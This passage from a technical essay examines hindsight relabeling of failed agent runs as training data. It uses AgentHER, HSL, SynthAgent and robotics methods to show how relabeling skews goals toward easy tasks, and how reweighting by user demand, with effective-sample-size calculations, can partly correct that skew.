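4. A script pairs the new instruction with the old actions for supervised fine-tuning. It also creates preference data, which train the model to find the recorded actions more likely under the new instruction than under the original one.

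The user's original request therefore stays in the data only as an example of what the actions did not accomplish.

For the main test, Ding collected 3,000 failed WebArena runs from an agent based on GPT-3.5, along with 500 successful runs. The pipeline accepted 71.5% of the failures. The table shows how a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, performed on 200 WebArena tasks that were not in the training data.

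| Training data | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 8.2% |
| Failures with their original instructions | 13.9% |
| Successes only | 17.8% |
| AgentHER with random instructions | 20.4% |
| AgentHER | 26.5% |

Across four models, AgentHER beat training on successes alone by 7.6 to 8.7 points on WebArena and 7.6 to 11.4 points on ToolBench. For the small model, the ToolBench gain was 10.8 points on single-tool tasks and 12.4 points on tasks that combine tools from different categories. If the relabeled data was skewed toward easy goals, the skew did not prevent improvement on the harder tasks.

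The result with random instructions complicates the explanation, because it beat training on successes by 2.6 points, or 30% of AgentHER's full gain of 8.7, although the instructions had nothing to do with the actions. The actions may teach the model how the websites work, whatever the instruction. But that can't fully explain the gain, because failures with their original instructions did worse than successes alone. The version with random instructions probably kept AgentHER's filters and preference training, which could account for some of the difference.

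The 2.6 points also amount to only about five of the 200 test tasks. Ding averaged the results over three training runs, which reduces the noise from training but not from the choice of test tasks. Correct instructions added another 6.1 points, so they seem to matter. But AgentHER's gain is a poor measure of how well its goals match the tasks.

### Requests that disappear

AgentHER can relabel a failed run only if the agent accomplished something in it. In 363 of the 3,000 WebArena failures, the agent repeated an action at least three times before stopping. The pipeline accepted 21.5% of these runs and 78.4% of the others. Looping runs therefore made up 12% of the failures but less than 4% of the relabeled data. If certain requests tend to make the agent loop, those requests lose most of their influence on the new goals.

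Relabeling drops the hardest condition from other requests. In one of Ding's two worked examples, a user wants a list of a software project's open issues that have not been updated in the last 30 days. The agent finds 11 open issues, filters for recent updates and gets 8. It then reports that there are no stale issues. The relabeled instruction asks for all open issues with their labels and dates, so it no longer requires the agent to pick out the stale ones.

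Ding says the agent failed because there were no stale issues, but judging by the numbers, there appear to have been three. If so, the agent had the answer on its screen and made a mistake in the last step. Relabeling turns the run into a success by removing that step. The agent's closing summary mentions only 8 issues, although the new instruction asks for all.

The other example starts with a request for a Michelin-starred Italian restaurant in Hangzhou that has a vegan menu and is open after 9 p.m. on Sundays. No restaurant qualifies, and the new instruction is to find the best-rated Italian restaurant with a vegan menu. This is a reasonable request, but the relabeled example doesn't teach an agent to say clearly that nothing qualifies, which is what the original user needed.

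Two examples can't show how often this happens, but the mechanism is general. If a run fails because it doesn't meet one condition, no truthful new instruction for that run can require that condition.

The quality checks would not catch the change. AgentHER prompts the relabeler for a natural and plausible request, but the second model checks only whether the run satisfies it. The human raters, who accepted 97.1% of the sampled WebArena pairs, also judged only whether the run satisfied the request. They did not see the original instruction, so they could not notice that a task had become easier, and nobody asked them whether a user would want it done.

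### What a divergence of 0.31 means

To compare the goals themselves, Ding used a language model to turn each goal into a list of numbers, with similar goals getting similar numbers, and then grouped the goals into 18 clusters. The 2,144 relabeled goals covered 14 clusters, while the goals of the 500 successful runs covered 11. The three additional clusters were price-range comparison, cross-domain search and conditional retrieval.

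Ding also reports a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.31 between the two sets. If $P_i$ and $Q_i$ are the shares of cluster $i$ in each set, the divergence is

$$\operatorname{JSD}(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_i P_i\ln\frac{P_i}{M_i}+\frac12\sum_i Q_i\ln\frac{Q_i}{M_i},\qquad M_i=\frac{P_i+Q_i}{2}.$$

It is 0 if the shares are identical and $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, if the sets have no cluster in common. A value of 0.31 would result, for example, if the sets matched on 55% of their goals and had nothing in common in the other 45%. (With base-2 logarithms, the maximum is 1 and the unmatched part would be 31%. Ding doesn't state the base, but gives a related measure in units that use the natural logarithm.)

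Ding concludes that the relabeled goals complement the successful ones. That is a fair reading of the new clusters, but the divergence only measures how much the two sets differ, not whether the difference is useful variety or a bad mix.

Relabeling must also have changed the proportions among the 11 clusters that the two sets share, because entropy rose more than the three new clusters can explain. Entropy, a related measure, is higher when goals are spread more evenly over more clusters. It rose from 1.83 to 2.47, which is equivalent to going from 6.2 equally common clusters ($e^{1.83}$) to 11.8. Adding three clusters without changing the relative proportions of the others could have raised that number to at most 9.2.

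Whether the new proportions are better depends on what users ask for. Suppose half of an agent's successes are searches and half are account changes. Relabeled data with 90% searches and relabeled data with 10% searches would have the same divergence from the successes, about 0.10. If searches make up 90% of users' requests, the first set matches those requests, while the second has far too few searches.

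The successful runs poorly represent what users request, so comparing the relabeled goals with the original goals of the same 3,000 failures would be more informative. This would show which requests relabeling adds and which it removes, and Ding already has the data.

Even that comparison would be with WebArena's 812 benchmark tasks, which people wrote to test agents. The number of tasks of each kind doesn't match how often anyone needs them. The clusters probably also reflect a goal's topic more than its difficulty, so both versions of the issue-list task would likely end up in the same cluster.

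Ding states a theorem that, given enough failures, the relabeled goals will with high probability have higher entropy than the successful ones. The proof sketch assumes that the new goals are as varied as the original ones. That assumption fails if runs with many different goals all get stuck in the same place, as in the earlier example of a website where most attempts got no further than the settings page.

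### Instructions written before and after the attempt

Other projects create training data for web agents without starting from user requests. An agent explores a website, and a language model writes instructions based on what the agent finds. Some of these methods label a finished trajectory, as AgentHER does, while others propose a task and then have an agent attempt it.

*BAGEL* does both in turn, labeling trajectories and then attempting the labels. In Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *SynthAgent*, the researchers describe a related method, NNetNav, which has a language model label the agent's exploration and cuts off branches on the basis of those labels. They also rebuilt three other methods with the same language model, GPT-4.1, and compared them with their own. The methods differ in when they write the instruction:

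- Self-Instruct writes tasks from a few examples without visiting the website.
- OS-Genesis clicks on something at random, and the language model proposes a larger task based on the result. An agent then attempts the task.
- Explorer starts with a vague task based on the home page and revises it at every step. The final instruction therefore depends on what the agent did, which makes Explorer the closest of the four to hindsight relabeling.
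- SynthAgent sorts the buttons and links on each page by function and tries up to two from each group. It proposes a task after each try and revises the task later only if the agent runs into a problem.

The table gives the average number of actions per trajectory and a diversity score from 0 to 100 that GPT-5.1 assigned to a sample of 100 tasks. The last column shows how Qwen2.5-VL-7B performed on WebArena after training on each dataset.

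| Method | Actions | Diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 6.3 | 69 | 11.5% |
| OS-Genesis | 5.1 | 65 | 13.3% |
| Explorer | 20.5 | 46 | 4.4% |
| SynthAgent | 7.5 | 82 | 20.8% |

The diversity scores are uncertain because the paper's text gives 83 for OS-Genesis and 54 for Explorer, which doesn't match its table. But the text and the table both rank SynthAgent first and Explorer last.

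Explorer's longer trajectories did not mean its tasks were more ambitious. It changed its task 8.6 times per run on average, and 68.3% of its runs hit the 30-action limit without finishing. Tasks from the other three methods took five to eight actions.

Wang and colleagues describe the tasks of an earlier web agent trained with Self-Instruct as often simple and repetitive, because the method mostly explored websites superficially. OS-Genesis often proposed tasks involving things that did not exist on the site. The original Explorer worked only on pages that don't require a login, which ruled out most tasks involving a user's own account.

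SynthAgent has a milder form of the same skew as relabeling. When the agent gets stuck, the language model may rewrite the task, and one of its rules is to "downscope or simplify when blocked". A task made easier because the agent couldn't do it is effectively a hindsight goal. The model rewrote each task twice on average. These revisions do help on this benchmark, where the trained agent's success rate fell from 20.8% to 15.9% without them.

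Wang and colleagues also plotted the tasks next to WebArena's human-written ones and report that SynthAgent's distribution closely resembled that of the human-written tasks. This is the same kind of comparison as Ding's, against the same benchmark, but it relies on judging a plot by eye. The plot was made with t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and can distort distances and densities, so it can't establish that the proportions match.

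Training on the test tasks themselves did not guarantee better results either. Wang and colleagues trained the same model on WebArena's test tasks, with trajectories from GPT-4.1, and it reached only 16.4%, less than with SynthAgent. A different model, UI-TARS, did better with the test tasks (23.5%) than with SynthAgent (17.3%). GPT-4.1 itself solved only a quarter of the tasks, so many of its trajectories may have been poor examples of how to achieve the right goals.

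*Structured Distillation of Web Agent Capabilities Enables Generalization* (2026) introduced a more recent dataset, A3-Synth, which contains 3,000 tasks, 500 for each of six WebArena sites. The paper describes WebArena's human-written tasks as out of distribution relative to A3-Synth's instructions. The trained agents still improved on other benchmarks with unfamiliar websites, so they learned skills that carry over to different tasks.

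An even split makes these datasets easier to build, but it skews them by covering rarely used parts of a website as heavily as popular ones. Relabeling causes a different skew, toward what is easy for the agent.

### What people ask agents to do

The most detailed data on requests to web agents come from Perplexity, which makes a browser called Comet with a built-in agent. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) classified every agent request that 100,000 users made between July and October 2025. They counted only requests in which the agent controlled the browser or acted in another application, which excluded ordinary questions and web searches.

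Productivity tasks made up 36% of these requests, learning and research 21%, media 16% and shopping 10%. The top 10 of 90 tasks accounted for 55% of requests. The most common was help with course exercises, at 9.4%, followed by summarizing research information and editing documents.

These requests differ noticeably from the tasks in WebArena-based datasets. The version of WebArena that Wang and colleagues used has an online shop, a content management system, a forum, a software development platform and a map. Google's document tools and email services together accounted for 23% of Comet requests, but this version has neither kind of service. SynthAgent collects up to 500 examples from each of the five sites, so a full dataset would be 20% software development and 20% maps. On Comet, GitHub received 1.9% of requests and Google Maps 2.2%. Including smaller competitors would raise these shares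 somewhat, but probably not close to 20%.

Yang and colleagues caution that their users were early adopters. The study period also included the start of the university year and a student promotion, which may explain some of the coursework. They excluded business accounts and requests that triggered several separate calls to the browser or other applications. They describe these multi-call requests as rare, but some may have been unusually complex. When labeling individual tasks, their classifier agreed with a reference set of 1,000 requests 81% of the time.

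The study measured how often people made each request, but not how difficult it was or whether the agent succeeded. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on difficulty for Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other work. The paper used a language model to estimate how long each request would take an experienced person.

In December 2025, 35.4% of active individual Codex users sent at least one request that would take a person an hour or more. By May 2026, the share was 70.2%. For requests of eight hours or more, it rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. The share of requests that are this long could be much smaller than the share of users who send them. If one request in 50 is long, someone who sends 5 requests has a 10% chance of sending at least one long one, and someone who sends 20 has a 33% chance. Part of the increase could come from people using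 Codex more often.

Hours of programming don't translate into browser actions, so the numbers can't be compared directly with SynthAgent's average of 7.5 actions. But they do suggest that users are asking for longer tasks over time, so a dataset that matched their requests in late 2025 might contain too few long tasks half a year later.

Johnston and colleagues also found that the first message in a session was more than twice as likely as the fourth to ask for work that would take a person over an hour. People seem to start with a large task and then ask for smaller changes. Each of AgentHER's fine-tuning examples contains one instruction and one response, so the examples don't show an agent how to handle these follow-ups.

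Studies of chatbots are a weaker guide to what people want from agents. Johnston and colleagues cite earlier research in which nearly half of ChatGPT prompts asked for information or advice, whereas Codex users mostly ask for work to be done. Anthropic has published similar studies of conversations with Claude. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools that agents can use, notes that most evidence on usage comes from American platforms and few studies break usage down by how directly an agent affects the world.

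### Direct comparisons

The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study of coding benchmarks. *RealSWE* (2026) compares 718 requests that developers made to coding agents with 1,229 problem statements from two versions of SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs. It finds that 88% of the real requests contained very little information (for example, "Server crashes on empty input, fix it"), compared with 7% of the benchmark's problem statements. The other benchmark statements often included details such as the steps to reproduce an error.

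This gap could carry over to relabeled data. Because Ding's relabeler copies the style of benchmark instructions, it may also write more complete requests than users do. An agent trained on these requests may get little practice at working out what users leave unsaid in short ones, although Ding's tests don't cover this.

*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (2026) finds that synthetic and real questions also differ in topic. It studied a system that answers questions from a collection of documents. Questions written by a language model were spread across the whole collection, while real users mostly wanted a few pages, such as those on class schedules and exam deadlines. A system that always returned the five most requested pages scored 0.545 on the real questions and 0.233 on the synthetic ones. The study involved no agents, but SynthAgent and A3-Synth are also designed to spread their tasks widely.

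Neither paper covers relabeled trajectories, and no published study appears to have compared the goals in such data with a sample of real requests to agents. A first attempt would not be difficult, because Yang and colleagues published their list of 90 tasks and the shares of the most common ones, and researchers could sort AgentHER's 2,144 goals into the same categories. They would also need to compare how many conditions the goals and the requests contain, since sorting by topic would not capture conditions like the stale issues and the Michelin star.

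If relabeled data closely matched usage logs, that could be partly because both leave out the same hard tasks. Usage logs record what people ask of the agents they have, and people may stop asking for things that agents do badly. Long Codex requests increased as the models improved, which is consistent with this.

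## Can the mix of goals be corrected?

A developer can correct the proportions of the goals an agent has achieved, but doing so makes the data noisier and cannot add goals the agent has never achieved. For language agents, the most detailed attempt at such a correction so far is hindsight supervised learning (HSL), the method behind the earlier example of a mug in a fridge. Li and colleagues designed it partly to keep easy goals from making up most of the data.

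### Hindsight supervised learning

HSL collects new data throughout training. At each step, the agent attempts 18 instructions from the training set, and a larger language model lists every goal the agent achieved in each attempt, including those it met on the way to a success. For each goal, HSL keeps the trajectory up to the action that achieved it. These examples go into a buffer that holds only the latest 100, so the data change as the agent improves.

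The larger model also marks which actions were relevant to the new goal. Suppose an agent searches four cabinets for a cup, gives up and puts a mug in the fridge. The searches didn't help put the mug in the fridge, so training ignores the agent's predictions for those actions, although the actions stay in the history that the agent reads. This masking improves each example but doesn't change the mix of goals.

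The mix changes when HSL draws examples from the buffer. It draws each one with a probability proportional to

$$w=\left(\frac{n}{T}\right)^{\alpha} n,$$

where $n$ is the number of relevant actions and $T$ the number of all actions. The fraction $n/T$ favors efficient examples, and the factor $n$ is a rough measure of difficulty. With $\alpha=1$, an example with 2 relevant actions out of 4 gets a weight of 1, and one with 12 out of 15 gets 9.6. Li and colleagues used $\alpha=0.8$, which gives 1.1 and 10.0.

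HSL also trains on real demonstrations, which show correct solutions to the original instructions. They get 70% of the weight in the training loss, and the relabeled examples get 30%. This may do more for the mix of goals than the sampling weight does. In the earlier example of an account-management website, refunds made up 2.2% of the relabeled data and 40% of users' requests. If the real demonstrations matched the requests, the share of refunds in the combined loss would be

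$$0.3\times0.022+0.7\times0.4=0.29.$$

The catch is that HSL needs those demonstrations, and a shortage of them is a common reason for relabeling in the first place.

### The coverage ratio

Li and colleagues justify the design with a bound on how far the trained agent $\pi_\theta$ can be from an optimal policy $\pi^*$. Let $\pi_H$ be the policy that perfectly imitates the relabeled data. Their Theorem 1 states that

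$$\Delta(\theta)\le \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}\big[D(\pi^*\|\pi_\theta)\big]+C_T\,\kappa\sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_H}\big[D(\pi_H\|\pi_\theta)\big]}+C_T\,\delta_E.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the average difference between the agent's action probabilities and the optimal ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The two expectations therefore measure how poorly the agent fits the real and the relabeled demonstrations. The constant $C_T$ is $2(T-1)$, where $T$ is now the maximum number of steps in an attempt.

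The discrepancy $\delta_E$ measures how much the relabeled behavior differs from optimal behavior, and masking is meant to reduce it. The coverage ratio $\kappa$ concerns the mix of data. Every combination of situation and instruction has a frequency under the optimal policy and a frequency in the relabeled data, and $\kappa$ is the largest ratio of the first to the second.

If the relabeled data for the account website differed from optimal behavior only in the mix of tasks, the refunds would make $\kappa$ 0.4/0.022, or about 18. If a requested task never occurred in the relabeled data, $\kappa$ would be infinite. The proof assumes this doesn't happen.

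(The appendix defines both frequencies with the same distribution of instructions. Taken literally, this would cancel the mix of tasks out of $\kappa$. But Li and colleagues use $\kappa$ to explain why too many easy instructions do harm, and the calculation here follows that reading.)

The bound is too loose to predict an agent's performance. In the household tasks described below, an attempt can have 40 steps, so $C_T$ is 78. A discrepancy $\delta_E$ of just 0.013 then pushes the bound above 1, the largest value $\Delta$ can have. The proof also drops an additive constant of 1/4, but this does not change which policy minimizes the bound, so the theorem is still a useful guide to what the data should look like.

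### What reweighting contributed

Li and colleagues tested HSL on three benchmarks: ALFWorld (household tasks described in text), PlanCraft (crafting items in a simplified version of Minecraft) and WebShop (buying products in a simulated online shop). The agent was a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and the relabeler was Llama-3.3-70B. The table shows success rates in percent, except for WebShop, where the score measures how well a purchase matches the request. DPO trains the agent to prefer real demonstrations to its own failures.

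| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | PlanCraft | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.1 | 78.4 | 70.0 | 63.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning and HSL | 93.6 | 97.8 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| DPO | 85.7 | 82.8 | 71.3 | 69.5 |
| DPO and HSL | 92.9 | 94.8 | 75.4 | 70.5 |

The gains are largest on ALFWorld, where one attempt can achieve several goals, and smaller on WebShop, where it can achieve only one. The ALFWorld result was consistent over three random seeds. In new rooms, the agent solved an average of 96.3% of tasks with HSL and 75.9% without it. The relabeler solved only 21% of those tasks when it had to choose the actions, so the agent did not simply learn to copy a stronger one.

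Li and colleagues then removed one part of HSL at a time. The next table shows the success rate in new rooms for different numbers of real demonstrations. "Failures only" means relabeling just the last goal achieved in each failed attempt, as earlier methods do.

| Real demonstrations | No relabeling | Failures only | HSL without masking | HSL with equal weights | Full HSL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
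| 800 | 55.2% | 67.9% | 58.2% | 80.0% | 83.6% |
| 1,600 | 64.2% | 72.4% | 82.1% | 88.1% | 96.3% |
| All (over 3,200) | 78.4% | 70.2% | 90.3% | 93.3% | 97.8% |

The last two columns differ only in the sampling weight. The weight added 3.6, 8.2 and 4.5 points in new rooms, but only 2.9, 0.7 and 0 points in familiar ones. Judging by the percentages, the test in new rooms has 134 tasks, so the largest gain is 11 tasks. The effect is probably real but modest. Its cause is unclear because the weight favors efficient examples as well as long ones. Testing $w=n$ and $w=n/T$ separately would show whether the mix of goals mattered.

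In the "failures only" results, relabeled failures helped when real demonstrations were scarce but lowered success from 78.4% to 70.2% when they were plentiful. Li and colleagues point out that a better agent produces fewer failures to relabel. This explains why the benefit shrinks, but not why the agent does worse than it would without relabeling. One possible reason is that the few remaining failures supply a narrow set of goals, which still get 30% of the weight.

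Even with the sampling weight, the mix of goals did not match that of the original tasks. In the real demonstrations, tasks that involve putting one object somewhere are about as common as tasks that involve putting two, but in the relabeled data the one-object tasks are roughly twice as common. Examining an object under a lamp makes up less than 10% of the original data and less than 5% of the relabeled data. With 800 real demonstrations, the agent succeeded at putting one object somewhere every time but at the lamp task only 55% of the time.

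Because the sampling weight is based on length, it may even favor the washing task over the lamp task, although the lamp task is rarer and the agent is worse at it. Finding an object and switching on a lamp while holding it takes fewer actions than finding an object, washing it and putting it away.

Length is generally a poor substitute for demand. Suppose the three tasks on the account website take 2, 6 and 12 actions, all of them relevant. The weights then change the tasks' shares of the data from 80%, 18% and 2% to 55%, 36% and 9%. This is closer to the 20%, 40% and 40% that users ask for, but only because these users want the long tasks. If 80% of requests were for the settings page, the unweighted data would already match that share, and the weights would make the mix worse.

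### Weighting by demand

A developer who knows how often users ask for each task can give each one an importance weight equal to its share of users' requests divided by its share of the relabeled data.

| Task | Examples | Weight of each example | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the settings page | 900 | 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 | 225 |
| Change the billing address | 200 | 0.4/0.178 = 2.25 | 450 |
| Cancel a subscription with a refund | 25 | 0.4/0.022 = 18 | 450 |

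The total weights now match the proportions of the requests. But 25 examples carry 40% of the weight, which makes anything the model learns from the weighted data noisier. The effective sample size measures this loss of precision.

Suppose each example $i$ provides an independent measurement $x_i$ with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance of the weighted average is

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}\right)=\sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_i w_i^2}{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}.$$

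An ordinary average of $N$ measurements has variance $\sigma^2/N$. The effective sample size is the $N$ for which the two variances are equal:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{1125^2}{900\times0.25^2+200\times2.25^2+25\times18^2}\approx138.$$

The 1,125 weighted examples therefore carry as much information about users' tasks as about 138 examples with the right mix. If $q_g$ is the share of requests for task $g$ and $n_g$ is its number of examples, the same formula becomes

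$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{1}{\sum_g q_g^2/n_g}.$$

This form shows which new data would help. Another 900 examples of the settings page would raise the effective sample size from 138.0 to 138.5, while 25 more examples of refunds would raise it to 247.

The number is only a rough guide for training a neural network. The network may learn part of the refund task from examples of opening the settings page, so the weighted data could be worth more than 138 examples. But a network large enough to reproduce every demonstration exactly can end up behaving much the same whatever the weights are.

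Large weights also magnify labeling errors. When Li and colleagues checked 200 relabeled examples by hand, 180 were correct. If a tenth of the refund labels were wrong, the false labels would make up 0.2% of the unweighted data but 4% of the weighted data.

Capping the weights limits both problems. With a cap of 5, the effective sample size rises to 378, but refunds get only 16% of the total weight instead of 40%. The method from Pong and colleagues allows a similar compromise by weighting rare states less strongly. They also found that drawing examples in proportion to their weights gave less noisy results than multiplying each example's loss by its weight. But drawing the same 25 refunds repeatedly adds no new information about them.

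With a random sample of 200 requests, a developer would estimate a task's true 40% share of demand to within about 7 percentage points. Sorting the requests into tasks is harder than estimating demand, because the weights correct only the differences that the categories capture. If all refunds were one category and the agent achieved only simple ones, a weight of 18 would give the model more practice at simple refunds and none at complicated ones.

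### Goals that never occur

Suppose 10% of users also want to close their account, and no attempt has ever achieved this. The weight would be 0.1/0, which is undefined, and the effective sample size for the full range of requests would be zero. Changing the weights on the other tasks can't fix this, because the data contains no example of how to close an account.

The remaining option is to collect new trajectories on the tasks users request. The trained model succeeds at refunds 10% of the time, so 250 attempts would yield about 25 more examples. At a success rate of 1%, getting 25 examples would take about 2,500 attempts.

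The formula for the effective sample size also gives a way to divide the attempts among tasks. If the agent succeeds at task $g$ with probability $p_g$, it needs $1/p_g$ attempts per example on average. Minimizing $\sum_g q_g^2/n_g$ for a fixed number of attempts gives each task a share of the attempts proportional to $q_g/\sqrt{p_g}$. With the success rates from the account website (95%, 60% and 10%), 10% of the attempts go to the settings page, 26% to the billing address and 64% to refunds.

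With 1,000 attempts divided this way, the successes would have an effective sample size of about 254, compared with 205 if the attempts followed the mix of requests. Both exceed the 138 from the original 1,125 labels, although a less capable agent produced those labels.

The rule fails for a task with a success rate of zero, since no number of attempts produces an example. A person or a stronger model then has to demonstrate the task, or the agent has to work up to it through easier goals.

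### Moving toward requested goals

Robotics researchers worked on this problem before it arose for language agents. Their methods differ in which goals the agent should practice, and several are designed to have it practice the requested goals.

Manela and Biess combined their filter, which drops goals that were already satisfied, with a way of prioritizing the rest. The designer supplies the distribution of actual goals, and the method smooths it so that nearby goals count too. It then compares the smoothed distribution with the goals already in the buffer and prioritizes achieved goals of kinds that are still too rare there. The distribution can be uneven, so in principle a designer could base it on how often users request each goal.

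Prioritization did little without the filter. When a simulated hand had to throw a ball, prioritization alone reduced the divergence from the target distribution only from 2.03 to 1.66, while the filter alone reduced it to 0.34 and both together to 0.23. This is probably because every achieved goal in an attempt is the same if the hand never moves the ball, which leaves prioritization nothing to choose from. Prioritization was more useful once the agent moved the ball. For the robot arm, adding it to the filter reduced the divergence from 0.86 to 0.31. The method does not work if objects can start out among the requested goals, which ruled out the standard robot tasks.

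Fang and colleagues' curriculum-guided HER picks sets of goals that score well on a weighted sum of diversity and closeness to the requested goal, according to *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020). Diversity has more weight early in training, and the emphasis gradually shifts to closeness. Manela and Biess object that the method compares each achieved goal only with the goal requested in that attempt, so it may pass over goals that would help with other requested goals.

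Both methods choose among goals that the agent has already achieved. Ren, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Exploration via Hindsight Goal Generation*, also changed what the agent attempts next. They bound the cost of the mismatch between practiced and requested goals. If success changes smoothly from one goal to nearby ones, then

$$V(\mathcal{T}^*)\ge V(\mathcal{T})-L\,D(\mathcal{T},\mathcal{T}^*).$$

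$V(\mathcal{T})$ is the agent's average value on the practice goals $\mathcal{T}$, and $V(\mathcal{T}^*)$ is its average value on the requested goals. $D$ is the distance between the two sets of goals, and $L$ limits how quickly the value can change with distance. The method chooses practice goals that make the right-hand side as large as possible, so they must be achievable and close to the requested goals.

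Suppose a robot should push a box 30 cm and has moved it 5, 15 and 20 cm in different attempts. Let the success rate stand in for the value, and let $L$ be 0.03 per centimeter.

| Practice goal | Distance to requested goal | Success rate now | Score now | Success rate later | Score later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 25 cm | 95% | 0.20 | 100% | 0.25 |
| 15 cm | 15 cm | 70% | 0.25 | 100% | 0.55 |
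| 20 cm | 10 cm | 10% | −0.20 | 90% | 0.60 |

The robot first practices the 15 cm push. Once it has improved, the 20 cm push has the highest score, and attempts at that distance may move the box even further. The method selects 50 or 100 such goals at a time, with at most one from each past trajectory.

In a simulated pushing task, HER's substitute goals stayed near the box's starting position for many rounds, while the new method's goals moved steadily toward the target. Across eight robot tasks, the new method clearly outperformed HER on four and did about as well on the other four. Ren and colleagues describe those other tasks as too simple or too difficult to show a difference. They had modified the tasks to make the improvement easier to see, for example by placing the starting positions far from the targets. The advantage may be smaller when starting positions and targets overlap.

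The method also needs a useful measure of the distance between goals. When a wall stood between the box and the target, straight-line distance was a worse guide than the length of a path around the wall. Distance is harder to measure well when the goals are instructions in words. "Cancel the subscription" and "renew the subscription" differ by one word, but practicing one may be poor preparation for the other.

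### Uniform and instructive goals

Pong and colleagues' Skew-Fit aims for an even spread of goals, which is a natural target when nobody knows what users will ask for. It uses this spread both to relabel trajectories and to choose practice goals.

In a simulated task with a ball, a robot trained with the competing methods picked up the ball about as rarely late in training as after the first 100,000 steps. With Skew-Fit, the robot began to practice picking it up after a few chance successes. However, the simulated tests with camera images drew their goals uniformly, so they measured performance on the same mix of goals that Skew-Fit is designed to produce. They don't show how well the method would do if users wanted only a few of the possible states.

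Luu and Yoo aim for instructive goals instead. They first pick attempts with a large average gap between the Q-value and its Bellman target, then pick goals with a large gap from those attempts. A method that prioritized single steps needed 1.9 times as many samples as the full procedure.

A large gap can also come from chance. If an action works half the time, its outcome differs from even a perfect estimate on every attempt, so the gap never closes. In a stochastic environment, the method could keep returning to goals with unpredictable outcomes rather than goals the agent can still learn to reach. Neither version of the target is based on what users request.

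### Choosing the task a trajectory fits best

A single trajectory may be a partial success at several tasks, and the choice between them affects the mix. Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, warn that assigning each trajectory to the task with the highest reward would often send most of them to the easiest task. They propose inferring the task that the behavior was best suited to, which is the problem that inverse reinforcement learning addresses. For a trajectory $\tau$ with total reward $R_g(\tau)$ on task $g$, they choose the label with probability

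$$q(g\mid\tau)\propto p(g)\,\exp\big(R_g(\tau)-\log Z(g)\big).$$

The factor $p(g)$ is the desired distribution of tasks, which could be users' demand. $Z(g)$ is large for tasks where high rewards are easy to get, so subtracting $\log Z(g)$ removes the advantage of easy tasks.

Suppose one trajectory earns 10 on an easy task and 1 on a hard one, and another earns 9 and 4. If we labeled each trajectory with the task that gave it the highest reward, both would get the easy label. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate $Z(g)$ by averaging $e^{R_g}$ over a batch of data. For these two trajectories, $\log Z$ is about 9.62 for the easy task and 3.36 for the hard one. If both tasks are equally wanted, the trajectory that earned 10 and 1 gets the easy label with probability 94%, and the one that earned 9 and 4 gets the hard label with probability 78%.

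On six simulated goal-reaching tasks, the method learned at least as quickly as the alternatives, including HER. On versions of two tasks with much sparser rewards, only this method made progress. Another experiment tested the correction for easy tasks by adding a constant to one task's reward. The constant made no difference with $Z(g)$, but without $Z(g)$ that task received a disproportionate share of the labels, and a policy trained to imitate the trajectories performed poorly.

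The formula allows no such freedom when a goal is all or nothing. If every final state other than the goal has a reward of minus infinity, the only possible label is the state the agent reached, so the method becomes ordinary relabeling and the desired distribution $p(g)$ has no effect.

### Matching the requests made to language agents

Recent methods for language agents mostly control the content of each new instruction, not how often each kind of instruction occurs. AgentHER's relabeler, for example, has to match the style and complexity of the original request, but its prompt forbids reusing the request itself. This guards against copying a task the agent failed, but it may also discourage the relabeler from keeping the parts of the request that the agent did fulfill.

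Checking instructions one at a time can't correct their proportions. All 900 instructions to open the settings page could be natural, plausible and true, and the data would still contain only 25 refund instructions.

HSL restricts the content of the goals more tightly. For ALFWorld, the prompt lists the benchmark's six kinds of task, such as cleaning an object and putting it away, and instructs the relabeler to use only goals of those kinds. This excludes goals that won't be tested, but it requires a list in advance. Li and colleagues suggest that a future version could derive the list from a set of user instructions when there is no fixed one.

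They also acknowledge that goals an agent achieves by accident may have little value to users or even be malicious. They propose scoring each goal's usefulness by comparing it with users' instructions, and using a separate model to filter out harmful goals. Neither HSL nor AgentHER yet uses measured demand to set the weights or to decide which tasks the agent should attempt next.
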